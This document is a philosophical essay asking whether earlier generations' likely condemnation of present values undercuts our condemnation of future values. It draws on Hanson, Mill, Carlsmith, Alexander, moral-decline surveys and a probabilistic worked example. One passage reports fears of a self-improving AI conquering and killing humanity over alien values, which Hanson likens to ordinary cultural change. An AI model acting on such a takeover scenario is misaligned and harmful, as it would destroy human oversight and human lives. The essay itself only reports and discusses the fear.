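# Would Our Ancestors' Condemnation of Our Values Be a Reason to Accept Our Descendants' Values?

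## What is the argument, and who has made it?

In moral philosophy, the ancestor-condemnation argument is that our condemnation of later generations' values carries little weight, because earlier generations would have condemned much of what people now think is right. It bears on how much say the present should have over the values of the future. The economist Robin Hanson, who writes about the far future, has contributed most to the recent discussion, though parts of the argument are much older.

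Suppose a farmer from 1700 were set down in a present-day city. He would want some of what he saw, such as the clean water and the children who nearly all live to grow up. He would be shocked that many people worship no god, that unmarried couples share a home, and that the young contradict their elders without fear. He might decide that these people had become both rich and wicked. Now suppose a present-day reader is shown a future whose values are as far from hers as the city's are from the farmer's. Perhaps its inhabitants don't value privacy or romantic love, and miss them about as little as city-dwellers now miss deference to the head of the family. She condemns them, and the dispute is about how much weight her condemnation should carry, given that most people now give little weight to the farmer's.

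Value change here means a change over generations in what people hold to be good, right or worth having. Clean water is instead a gain in what people are able to do. Hanson separates the two in a conversation with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, one of several from 2023 that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. It is hard to say how much values have changed. In another of these conversations, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that people's instrumental values (those they hold for the sake of something else) change a lot, while a core, such as caring about happiness, stays the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared little about happiness by present standards. He also describes a ladder of abstraction. A person may accept the loss of a favourite song if people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop if there is still music, and the loss of music if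 people still enjoy something as complex and skilful. Values look more stable the more abstractly they are described, and Hanson sees no principle for choosing a rung on the ladder.

Moral progress is value change for the better, by a standard that somebody has to state, whereas drift is value change with no consistent direction. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) illustrates the difference with a toy model in which a culture's values vary on 26 parameters, each running from −1 to +1. One society might value racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. If the settings change at random, the result is drift, but each society will still find its predecessors worse because it judges them by its own values. If there is an objectively best set of values and cultures tend towards it, slowly and with relapses, the result is moral progress.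 Someone inside the model who compared her ancestors' settings only with her own could not tell whether drift or progress had occurred.

Under selection, some values become more common because their holders survive, copy themselves or win resources more than others do. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Unlike drift, selection can push values steadily in one direction, but that direction may have nothing to do with what is good. Hanson gives an extreme case in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. He counts this among the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

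### The argument in four steps

1. Our ancestors would have condemned our values.
2. Their condemnation gave no good reason to prevent our values from arising.
3. We stand to our descendants as our ancestors stood to us.
4. So our condemnation of our descendants' values gives no good reason to prevent those values from arising.

Step 1 is a claim about history, so historical evidence can support or undermine it. Step 2 is an evaluation, which people who hold the values in question tend to accept without much thought. Step 3 has to match step 2, so it isn't enough that both generations dislike what comes next. If our ancestors' condemnation was worthless because they were ignorant of something, for example, the parallel holds only if we are ignorant in a similar way.

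The conclusion also removes only one objection to our descendants' values and gives no reason in favour of them. To show that we should accept whatever they come to value, the argument needs a further premise, such as Hanson's claim in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that descendants deserve our favour even when they differ greatly from us.

Step 2 is also ambiguous, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* by restating Hanson's argument with the ancient Greeks in place of the farmer. We are glad that the Greeks did not steer the future towards people more like themselves, but almost any being is glad that the process that created it did not aim at different values. If we set off a future full of creatures bent on maximising suffering, they would be glad that we had not interfered. Carlsmith therefore asks instead whether the Greeks themselves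 would be glad, on reflection, that they had left our values alone. If a conversation could help Aristotle see that slavery is wrong, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson cannot easily use this argument, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values.

### Hanson's statements of it

Hanson laid out most of the pieces of the argument in the introduction to a 2016 book that forecasts a society of ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that think and work as those people would. You would shudder, he writes, at many of your farmer ancestors' attitudes to sex, marriage, religion, slavery, war and much else. You don't blame them for believing what others taught them, but you think humanity has since learned better. He adds that your descendants' habits and attitudes will probably differ from yours by as much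 as yours differ from your ancestors'. You can't count on the difference being an improvement, since in his view new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations. Much of what your descendants do will therefore seem wrong to you, and a good deal will seem merely weird.

He expects a gap this large because foraging, farming and industry each remade how people lived, and he thinks the next era will differ from ours as much as ours differs from the earlier ones. He suggests that fiction hides this from people, because historical novels portray our ancestors as more like us than they were, and science fiction does the same with our descendants.

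In this passage, Hanson describes us shuddering at our ancestors, but he writes only that we would seem weird to them, which is some way short of condemnation. He is also writing as a forecaster, and says he mainly tries to foresee what will be, rather than what should be. In the introduction, he therefore supports step 3 and removes the most comfortable ground for step 2, which is the belief that values have improved, but he does not draw the conclusion in step 4.

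He came closer to drawing it in a 2023 post on fear of the future, written when chatbots such as ChatGPT had prompted calls for a pause in AI development. Hanson makes three assumptions. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. Past trends and the best available theories suggest that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He infers that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviours, with or without AI. If this happens soon enough, some of them will be alive while we are, in conflict with us and more powerful.

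AI researchers call a system unaligned when its aims differ from those of the people it serves. Hanson argues that the human future was never going to be aligned in that sense. Many people fear a single AI that suddenly improves itself, conquers everyone and kills them for the sake of values they do not share. He thinks this scenario is closer to the ordinary future than they suppose. In his view, the main differences are that such an AI is made of metal and math, that it changes implausibly fast, and that a lone AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans.

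The third assumption is the boldest. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson estimates that the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, whereas doubling took 1,000 years a few centuries ago and a quarter of a million years 20,000 years ago. If values keep pace with growth, and growth speeds up as he expects, the future that would seem strange to the reader is less than three centuries away. At fifty times the average pace since 1700, a change as large as the one between the farmer and the city would take six or seven years. The ancestor-condemnation argument doesn't depend on this figure, though, because slower growth would only put the strange descendants further away.

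In the post, Hanson also makes claims similar to steps 1 and 2. He writes that if people had really understood what changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of the changes that have since occurred. If long-term change has been good on net, he argues, some of the credit belongs to widespread ignorance of the future. He worries that people who now foresee the future clearly will vote to stop the next big change, and then the one after that, until progress stops. Much of this depends on the changes having been good, but he gives no standard for judging that, and in 2016 he had told his readers that moral progress explains less of the changes than they think.

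He has since become more wary of value change. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a podcast about his 2024 essay on cultural drift, he calls it shocking that what seem to be the world's deepest values change within a person's lifetime. In later writing he argues that norms now change too fast for selection among cultures to weed out the harmful changes, and he advises his readers to beware. (By "drift" he means change that selection fails to check and that leaves a culture less able to sustain itself. The word has a wider sense in this report.) He judges value change by whether a culture can last, and someone could share that worry while giving no weight to what the farmer of 1700 would have thought.

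### Mill on the fallibility of ages

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made a well-known case that a whole age can be wrong in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that "ages are no more infallible than individuals". Every age has held opinions that later ages thought false and even absurd, and Mill thought it equally certain that future ages would reject many opinions common in his own. He observed that this rarely troubles people. They trust the world around them, although accident decided which world that was. The same causes that make a man a churchman in London, Mill wrote, would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

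Mill saw that this argument could prove too much. An objector may reply that governments have imposed bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody infers that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars, because fallible people still have to act on their best judgement. Mill agrees, but he rejects forbidding others to contest the opinion on which one acts. In his view, people may presume that an opinion is true if its critics have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed, but they may not assume its truth in order to stop anyone from trying to refute it.

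Mill therefore concludes that discussion should stay open, whereas Hanson's argument points towards leaving our descendants' values alone. A Victorian who followed Mill could still condemn the values he expected his great-grandchildren to hold, as long as he left the question open to debate. Later opinions have no extra authority for being later, since future ages are as fallible as past ones. The unborn can't join a discussion, so the closest we can come to applying Mill's rule between distant generations is probably to leave our successors able to reopen it.

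Mill was also hopeful because he thought people can correct their errors through experience and through discussion that shows how to interpret it. Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, thinks argument does little to change values, and that people mostly go along with changes in the world. If he is right, open discussion will do less to correct a society's values than Mill hoped.

### The track-record version and the consistency version

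The track-record version of the argument is that past condemnations were mostly mistaken, so ours probably are too. This is an induction, so the worse the record, the less weight the next condemnation deserves. The blogger algon33 describes a popular form of it in *The doomers were right*. People once warned that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that television would destroy the ability to read, and Socrates warned that books would harm memory, yet the world has thrived. algon33 points out that many such warnings came true. Books did reduce the reciting of epic poems from memory, and machines did put textile workers out of work. People now reject the critics' verdict that these changes were not worth having, but they do so using values the critics did not share. The track-record version therefore depends on the critics having been wrong about what is good, and it would count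 an ancestor who hated our way of life as mistaken even if that ancestor had foreseen it in every detail.

The consistency version holds that we cannot reject our ancestors' veto over us and claim one over our descendants, unless we can point to a relevant difference between the two cases. It concerns what a generation is entitled to do, however reliable its judgement, so it does not require that our ancestors made any mistake. It comes up in Lantz's account when Grace asks Hanson whether we shouldn't try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what we care about. Hanson answers that this seems neither feasible nor fair. He says that our ancestors took the same risk in allowing us to exist, and asks why our descendants shouldn't choose who they want to become, as we do. He compares restricting that choice to trying in 1960 to settle what all future computers could be like. He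 also tells Mowshowitz that if our ancestors had seen how strange things would get, and had coordinated to prevent it, we would not be here. Someone who thinks that no set of values is more correct than another could accept this version, but would have no use for the track-record version.

The main objection to both is that the past and the future may not be parallel in the way step 3 requires. Past changes in values may have been improvements, while future changes may result from selection among competing agents, which favours values that help their holders win.

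## Would earlier generations really have condemned our values?

We can't ask the farmer of 1700 what he thinks of our values, so step 1 rests on inference from what people of his time wrote and did. The essayist gwern, in *narrowing circle*, doubts that anyone could accurately describe how ethics changed over the centuries, since nobody has lived through them all and held the beliefs of each period.

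The premise is also ambiguous, because "would have condemned" can mean three things. One is the farmer's first reaction on seeing the city. Another is his informed judgement, which he would make if he knew all the relevant facts but kept his basic values (those he holds for their own sake). The third is his resident's judgement, which he would make after living in the city for many years, when his basic values might have changed too. For example, he might be horrified to meet an unmarried couple, then learn that their children are healthy and well taught, and twenty years later dote on a granddaughter who lives the same way.

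### First reactions

Step 1 is mostly safe as a claim about first reactions. Open, cheerful unbelief would have alarmed most Europeans of 1700. In England at that time, a divorce that allowed remarriage required a private Act of Parliament, so a society in which either spouse can apply for one would have looked lawless. A gentleman ready to fight over an insult would meet people who complain to someone in charge instead. His wife might wonder why they never see their second cousins but follow the marriages of celebrities. A slaveholder would be appalled to find black judges and legislators. Even in countries without slaves, many people thought that God had arranged the ranks of society. As late as 1848, the hymn "All Things Bright and Beautiful" taught children that God had made the rich man and the poor man "high and lowly", in a verse that most churches now leave out.

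But first reactions are poor evidence of what someone values. The farmer would also recoil from a surgeon cutting open a patient's chest, then stop objecting once he understood that the patient would otherwise die.

### What the facts would change

In a 2019 online debate, one participant divided changes in values into two kinds. The first kind benefits people who were once mistreated, and anyone who knew all the facts would agree that those people are now better off. His examples were the decline of slavery and racism and the growth of poor people's rights. The second kind shifts the balance a culture strikes between traits such as pride and humility, or honesty and tact, and he saw no reason to think that this balance keeps getting better. His examples were the loss of honour and of the extended family. He imagined an ancestor who grants that courts are fairer and more efficient than private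 revenge, but still asks why free men became so submissive.

He put slavery in the first group because he thought almost everyone in history would agree that it would be better to free a slave if the slave would be better off free and society would lose nothing. If so, people who defended slavery must have believed either that some people are better off as slaves, which is almost always a factual error, or that somebody who mattered gained enough from slavery to justify it. Information could correct the factual error. But as another participant pointed out, the master always loses the slave's labour when a slave is freed. A master could know exactly how much his slaves suffered and still put his own comfort first.

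A critic in the same debate went further, arguing that if there are no objective moral truths, slavery and racism look like basic values too. Slaveholders, he said, gave more weight to their own welfare than to their slaves', and racists gave more weight to people of their own race. It is then unclear why the end of slavery counts as correcting a mistake while the decline of the extended family counts as losing a value. The first participant replied that people who value the extended family usually want other people's families to stay close too, and he saw nothing comparable in slavery. He conceded that racism could be a basic value, and that slaveholders might have come to hold it sincerely after first using it as an excuse.

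The critic answered with speeches and writings from the American South on the eve of the Civil War. William Harris, whom Mississippi sent to Georgia to argue for secession, said that his state would rather see all its white people dead than living as the equals of black people. Another Southern writer appealed to the rank of white people who had no slaves to lose, telling them that their colour was "a title of nobility". These speeches and writings were meant to persuade, and they are full of false beliefs about race. Correcting those beliefs would have changed some minds. But a man who valued ranking above black people would lose that rank under emancipation however able they turned out to be, and these writers foresaw that loss quite accurately. Someone could therefore have been well informed and still favoured slavery, though this was probably rarer than favouring it out of ignorance.

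The facts make less difference to views about honour and kinship. One participant suggested, much as Grace does, that honour and family loyalty were only older means to things people still want. The person who made the two-kinds proposal agreed that honour had been useful, but thought people had also come to value it for its own sake, much as they value sex without caring whether it spreads their genes. An ancestor could learn that strong local loyalties encourage nepotism and organised crime, accept that this is a real drawback, and still think that a life without close ties to extended family is a poor one.

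Religious unbelief raises a different difficulty, because the ancestor and the unbeliever disagree about what the facts are. Telling a devout American of 1750 how rich his descendants have become would not settle this, since he had learned from the Gospel of Mark that it does not profit a man to gain the whole world and lose his own soul. If there is no God and he found this out, he would lose his main reason for condemning unbelief, though he might still think religion useful for keeping order. If there is a God of the kind he worshipped, knowing all the facts would confirm his verdict. Anyone who says what he would think "once he knew all the facts" is therefore assuming an answer to whether God exists.

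Learning the facts can also change basic values. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* illustrates this with a man called Bob and his beliefs about fetuses. If Bob wrongly thinks that fetuses are aware of the outside world, correcting him may change what he favours as a means without changing his basic values. But if he was confused about what consciousness is when he formed his idea of a person, clearing up the confusion would change the basic values he professes. Belief in God often resembles the second case, because it shapes what people value for its own sake. A devout ancestor who lost that belief might no longer share the values that led him to condemn us.

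Opponents of divorce relied partly on scripture and partly on predictions, which were often right. algon33 observes that some people warned against making divorce easier and ceasing to shame single mothers, and that the divorce rate then soared. (In the United States it has fallen since about 1980.) Others warned that tolerating homosexuality would lead to the acceptance of more conduct they considered degenerate, and by their standards it did. These critics largely foresaw the outcome they condemned, so their condemnation comes close to an informed judgement.

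The critics still got much wrong. algon33 thinks they tended to predict the ruin of society where only some disorder followed, and that they probably underestimated the benefits. J. R. R. Tolkien, for instance, wrote of a later age in which the boys of Gondor, a kingdom in his novels, played at being orcs and did damage. Pretending to be an orc is now an ordinary hobby, and it does little damage. algon33 also thinks the ancients would find our lives impoverished in many ways, since we seldom sing together for entertainment and children no longer roam alone. All these examples come from changes that did happen, which is partly why people remember the warnings. They show that critics could accurately foresee a change and condemn it, but we can't tell how often this happened without also counting the warnings that came to nothing.

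### Living in the later society

We have little evidence about the resident's judgement, because nobody has moved from 1700 to the present. The closest substitute is the judgement of old people who have lived through a smaller change. In the interview study *Adolescence then and now*, older adults regretted that the extended family of their childhood had become rarer, and some felt that parents and children were less close. They also thought that divorce, now more common, could weaken adolescents' sense of roots and identity. They held these views even after decades to get used to the changes. But they sounded more worried than condemning, and a small number of interviews can't show how common such regrets are.

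People do stop objecting to some things. The psychologists Protzko and Schooler, in *what i didnt grow up with is dangerous*, note that hardly anyone now complains, as Socrates did, that writing harms the young. But the people who don't complain grew up with books, so we can't tell from their contentment whether Socrates would have changed his mind if he had lived among them.

Even if he or the farmer would have changed his mind, it would be unclear why. Years among honest unbelievers would give a devout man evidence that people can behave well without religion, but not about what happens to their souls. A slaveholder treated for years by a black doctor would find it hard to keep believing that black people were inferior. Both men would also be under pressure to fit in, and a gentleman who no longer fought duels might forget why he had cared so much about insults. Europeans who moved to slaveholding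 colonies often got used to slavery. A change of mind after long residence therefore shows that a person can adapt to a society, whether good or bad.

### Which ancestors?

Our ancestors also disagreed among themselves. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery, and enslaved people already knew it was wrong. John Milton argued in 1643 that badly mismatched couples should be free to divorce. In the 1680s the French philosopher Pierre Bayle argued that a society of atheists could be orderly. The Catholic Church's Council of Trent had condemned duelling in 1563, more than a century before the farmer's time, so many pious people would have been pleased to see that part of the code of honour disappear.

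These dissenters show that our ancestors would not have been unanimous in condemning each of our values. A majority is enough for the argument, but its size varies. An overwhelming majority condemned unbelief. On slavery, the size of the majority depends on whether one counts the slaves, and someone who leaves them out has accepted the slaveholders' view of whose opinion matters. Many people today also disapprove of easy divorce or unbelief, so in these cases the farmer would be joining one side of a present-day dispute.

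### Complaints about decline

Old complaints about the young might seem to be direct evidence for step 1. In 1624 the London minister Thomas Barnes wrote that youth "were never more sawcie", and people had already been saying much the same for over two thousand years. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) examined why such complaints recur. In their first three studies, they asked a total of 3,458 American adults to compare today's children with the children of their own childhood. On average, people believed that children now respect their elders less and enjoy reading less, but not that they are less intelligent. People who themselves scored high on a trait believed more strongly that it had declined. Authoritarian people were more likely to think children had become less respectful, and well-read people to think they had become less interested in reading.

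Memory seems to be part of the reason. The more people said they enjoyed reading now, the more they remembered their childhood friends enjoying it, whatever their scores on a test of how well read they were. In another experiment, with 1,500 adults, the psychologists told each participant, at random, that they had scored in the top or bottom 15% on that test. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this memory led them to see less decline in today's children. The effect was very small. Protzko and Schooler accept that some real declines may have occurred, but they think it very unlikely that respect for elders has been falling steadily for 2,500 years.

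If moralists of the past worked in the same way, their writings may exaggerate how much their contemporaries condemned. A minister who prized deference, for example, would have been unusually quick to notice when people didn't show it.

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, found the same pessimism about people in general. They gathered 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most respondents said that morality had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar figure. In one of their own studies, 387 people rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different dates. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 5.13 for the year the respondent was born, and 5.14 for twenty years before that, so respondents placed the start of the decline at about the time they were born.

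To check whether the decline was real, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 survey questions about current behaviour, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before. Pollsters had asked some 4.5 million Americans these questions between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. They conclude that the decline is an illusion, and suggest that it arises because people notice bad news about strangers and forget bad events from the past.

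Their evidence that nothing declined is weaker than these figures suggest. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, points out that most of the questions about behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. On one of the few older ones, the share of Americans who find others trustworthy fell from about 45% to 30% in roughly fifty years. Yet the year explained only 0.8% of the variation in answers, because people differ so much within any one year that even a large shift in the average explains little. The claim that Americans have always been equally pessimistic is also open to doubt. *Bad to worse?* (2026) notes that the 177 survey results come from more than 70 different questions, which could hide a trend. Pollsters have repeatedly asked one question about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, and satisfaction clearly fell. Another frequent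 question showed no clear trend.

More importantly for step 1, Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded topics whose moral relevance had changed considerably, such as men holding doors for women, and topics on which people differ, such as going to church. They were asking whether people live up to standards that nearly everyone shares, and Barnes was complaining that people didn't. A preacher who calls the young disrespectful is accusing them of breaking a rule that he expects them to accept. We can learn little from his complaint about how he would judge people who had stopped believing in the rule.

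Alexander gives the example of an American born in 1940, who might have learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By 2020, on his figures, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and the rate of premarital sex had risen from 20% to 75%. Morals really had declined by the standards of that person's childhood, and no poll about kindness could show otherwise. Alexander says the same of the Roman historian Livy, whose complaint about declining morals Mastroianni and Gilbert quote as an early example of the illusion. Early Roman custom let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking, and Alexander thinks Livy would consider modern Americans "morally insane". Alexander also thinks that people judging by the standards of their childhood explains the survey results better than faulty memory does, because respondents rated people living forty years before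 they were born slightly lower than people living twenty years before. That difference, 5.05 against 5.14, is small enough to be chance.

Even people who see a general decline make exceptions. In the surveys that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of disabled people and of gay people. These changes help people who used to be treated badly, and they are the kind of change that an informed ancestor was supposed to accept. But the respondents were modern Americans, so their answers are only weak evidence of what anyone in 1700 would have said.

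Step 1 holds if it is limited to many ancestors and some of our values. Even knowing the facts, many would have condemned how little we care for honour, kinship or inherited rank, and those who kept their faith would have condemned our unbelief. Slavery is the example that most makes their condemnation seem worthless, but it fits this claim less well because so much of the support for slavery depended on false beliefs. Step 1 is more secure for honour and kinship, where it is much less obvious that our ancestors were mistaken.

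## If our ancestors were mistaken to condemn us, are we probably mistaken too?

Suppose that the farmer of 1700 and most of his contemporaries were wrong about us in the same way. According to the track-record version, we are then probably wrong about our descendants. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar inference, the pessimistic induction: past scientists had good evidence for theories that turned out to be false, so current theories are probably false too. Stokes (2017) raises the same worry about morality in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, asking how we can be sure that our moral beliefs aren't wrong if past ones turned out to be.

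The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that we probably have serious moral blind spots too. He thinks that nearly every earlier society oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, fought needless wars and tortured prisoners, and that many participants sincerely believed they were acting well. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams finds it hard to believe that ours is the one generation to have got everything right, especially since his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics*, Beckstead, also a philosopher, draws the same inference and stresses that people in the past were wrong even where they were very confident.

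Williams argues that we are probably wrong about something, but the track-record version needs more than this, because it doesn't follow that any particular condemnation is wrong. In his own example, someone who is 95% confident in each of 15 independent moral beliefs should put the chance that all 15 are right at 0.95^15, or about 46%. She should expect at least one mistake and still be 95% sure of each belief. Also, most of Williams's historical examples are practices that people wrongly accepted. If our own blind spots are like that (he mentions our treatment of food animals as a possible case), we condemn too little, and our descendants might correct this.

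So the induction supports the track-record version only if it is about condemnations of change. Its evidence is the share of once-condemned new values that proved to be improvements.

### What the induction needs

To count past condemnations as errors, we need a standard of error. Williams writes for moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. A relativist, who thinks moral truth depends on the outlook of a culture or a person, may have to say that many of our ancestors were right by their own standards, which leaves no record of error from which to infer that we are mistaken too. Few relativists want to go that far. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth, in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, gives the example of the Babylonians, who drowned women for adultery. Carlsmith's test offers a middle way, counting a condemnation as an error if the ancestor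 would have withdrawn it on reflection. Whatever the standard, it can't just be agreement with present values, because then our ancestors would be mistaken simply for disagreeing with us.

The sample also has to be fair. Abolition and votes for women come to mind first because they lasted, and people who live with a change usually approve of it. A fair sample would include changes that critics condemned and later generations were glad to be rid of. G. K. Chesterton attacked eugenics in 1922, when many educated people thought it enlightened, and hardly anyone now thinks he was wrong to. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog hosted by Reason, counts the fall of communism as moral progress. If it was, the people who condemned communism when it was new were right. The post also warns that people readily support new moral evils that build on biases they already have.

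It is clearer that our ancestors would have condemned our loss of honour and kinship than that they would have been mistaken to do so. With slavery, it is clearer that they would have been mistaken than that they would have condemned us. This makes it harder to choose a fair sample of their judgments. If we choose the clearest errors, we will leave out many of the clearest condemnations and make our ancestors look less reliable than they were.

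The next case must also be of the same kind as the old ones. Sherri Roush illustrates this with two old jokes in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, a paper about science. A man who has jumped off a 60-storey building remarks, as he passes the 40th floor, that all is well so far. A chicken that a farmer has fed every morning expects to be fed again on the morning he kills it. In both cases the record is perfect, but anyone who knows about falling, or about why farmers keep chickens, has a reason not to expect it to continue. Similarly, someone who knew what would cause the next change in values might have a reason not to expect it to turn out like the earlier ones. Smyth (2024), in *Backslide*, warns of a coming loss of moral knowledge if the social conditions that helped people acquire it begin to recede.

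Roush also says that we want an eyewitness to be about as confident as her record warrants. She should be nearly certain if she has been right 99% of the time, and ready to say "I don't know" if she has been right half the time. By the same rule, if past condemnations of change were right only a quarter of the time, and ours come from the same sort of judgement, we should be about 25% confident in ours. But Roush thinks reliability depends on method. Earlier scientists lacked the control groups, statistics and computers that scientists use now, so those earlier failures are poor evidence about present theories.

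It is much less clear that people now have better methods for judging values. In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, Smyth argues that if we claim to know better than our ancestors, we must explain why they went wrong where we went right, and that the usual explanations fail. Some philosophers say that our ancestors had the facts wrong, such as about women's ability to reason. Smyth replies that people often adopt such beliefs to defend a moral view they already hold. A man who calls cockroaches awful because they spread disease would probably still find them awful if he learned that they didn't. If Smyth is right, better information would have changed fewer slaveholders' minds than one might hope. This is consistent with the secessionists who cared above all about their rank.

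Others blame our ancestors' moral errors on class interest, selfishness or religion. Smyth accepts that these shaped past morality, but he sees no evidence that they shape ours any less. Belief in human equality owes a great deal to the belief that all souls are equal before God, and liberalism may have begun partly as the lower and middle classes' defence against terror by those above them. *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress* cites psychologists' work on two other weaknesses we share with our ancestors, motivated reasoning and the persistence of false beliefs after correction.

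This seems to support the track-record version by putting us in our ancestors' position, but if we are no better than they were at judging values, we have less reason to think that they were mistaken. A defender can reply that we judge abolition with hindsight, whereas slaveholders had to judge it beforehand, as we have to judge our descendants' values. People could be fairly good at judging past changes and bad at judging future ones. I think this is the best reply, though people who look back on a change have usually grown up with it and may approve of it out of habit.

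### A worked example

Suppose that we had a fair sample of ten changes that people condemned, and that eight of them proved to be improvements. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a probability for the next case. Let p be the long-run share of condemned changes that are improvements, and suppose that before looking at any history we think every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s improvements in n cases, the probability that the next change is an improvement is the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it fits the record:

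∫ p^(s+1) (1−p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1−p)^(n−s) dp = (s+1)/(n+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For eight successes out of ten, it is (8+1)/(10+2), or 75%.

The rule assumes that, for any given p, each case is independent of the others. Past changes in values were not independent. Abolitionists and early campaigners for women's right to vote used many of the same arguments and were often the same people. If all eight improvements belonged to one egalitarian movement and should count as a single case, and the two failures were separate, the record would be one improvement in three cases and the figure would fall to (1+1)/(3+2), or 40%.

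Even if we accept the 75%, it applies only if the next change is of the same kind. Let q be the probability that it is, and let r be the probability that it is an improvement if it isn't. The overall probability of an improvement is then 0.75q + (1−q)r. If q is 0.3 and r is 0.1, this comes to 0.225 + 0.07, or about 30%, and our condemnation is more likely right than wrong. Other values give quite different answers:

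| Chance that the next change is of the same kind (q) | Improvement, if r = 0.1 | Improvement, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 29.5% | 57.5% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has a defensible count of past changes to replace them. But the formula shows that the dispute is mostly over q and r, because a longer record of improvement would barely raise the overall figure. With 98 improvements out of 100, the rule gives 97% instead of 75%, but if q is 0.3 and r is 0.1, the overall figure rises only from about 30% to 36%.

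Hanson would presumably set q high, since he expects the next era to differ from ours much as ours differs from earlier ones. (He would question the 75%, because he thinks moral progress explains less of past change than people suppose.) *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021) argues that studying the past will become a less effective way to predict the future as time goes on, which would weaken his grounds for a high q. Williams remarks that people who changed society at random, without knowing what was wrong with it, would be as likely to make it worse as better, which suggests a value of about 0.5 for r. To set r as low as 0.1, we would need some reason to think that the process behind the change works against what is good.

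### Approving future values in advance

Some people reason that their traditionalist ancestors would have disapproved of racial equality and secularism. They consider themselves wiser than those ancestors, so they approve of whatever their descendants come to value. Scott Alexander calls this reasoning infuriating in *Book Review: Age of Em*, his 2016 review of Hanson's book on ems. He thinks the people who say this are imagining only values slightly more progressive than their own.

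Alexander recalls a science-fiction story set in an otherwise fairly standard future, with starships, aliens and plenty for everyone, where the law permitted a grave form of violence against other people. The inhabitants regarded objections to it as ignorant bigotry, much as many people now regard objections to homosexuality. Readers were furious with the author for even speculating about it. Alexander argues that the question of how much to worry about future values is interesting only when those values really violate ours, and that someone who approves of all future values except those too offensive to mention has not approved of very much.

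A reader who rejects the future in that story is trusting her own condemnation, regardless of the record of past condemnations. She might say, perhaps rightly, that such a future is very unlikely, but that doesn't tell her what to think of its values if they do arrive. To be consistent, a person who relied only on the record would have to say there is a 75% chance that legalising this violence would be an improvement, and I doubt anyone believes that.

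The mistake is to rely on the record of past condemnations alone. It supplies only a starting point, and we also know what the proposed change consists of. A 75% chance of improvement is odds of three to one. Suppose that changes which expose unwilling people to serious violence are twenty times as common among changes for the worse as among improvements. If a change has this feature, the odds of improvement fall to three to twenty, or a probability of about 13%. The record should make us doubt ourselves much more when our objection is vague, as it might be to a future without romantic love, than when we can say who would be hurt and how.

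Alexander admits that our traditionalist ancestors would have been as horrified by our era as some people are by a society of ems. He credits Hanson with describing future values that upset even people who say such things don't upset them. But he also asks whether a person can admit that her values are "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them no matter what. The track-record version of the argument doesn't work against someone who does this, because she never claimed that her values were correct and so can't be shown to be probably mistaken.

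### Doubt is not yet acceptance

For everyone else, a poor record is a reason to be less sure, but not yet a reason to accept what we condemn. Stokes thinks that a good theory of moral progress has to leave our beliefs open to revision without taking away their authority over us, and people do this in ordinary life. For example, a juror with some doubts about a defendant's guilt doesn't conclude that the defendant deserves praise.

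Doubt is a stronger reason to wait when a change can't be undone. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of being an improvement. If it is one, each of the next 100 generations gains one unit of whatever matters, and if it isn't, each loses one. Making the change irreversibly now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. If people could reverse a bad change after one generation, the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1, or 59.6. Waiting one generation, then making the change only if we have learned that it would be an improvement, gives 0.6 × 99, or 59.4. So waiting makes little difference if the change is reversible, but is worth nearly three times as much as going ahead if it isn't. The example optimistically assumes that waiting would settle the question, but waiting would still be better for the irreversible change if it resolved much of our doubt.

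Changes in values may be especially hard to reverse, because they change the people who would have to reverse them. A society can repeal a bad tax because its citizens still dislike paying it, but if people stopped caring about privacy, there might be nobody left who wanted to restore it.

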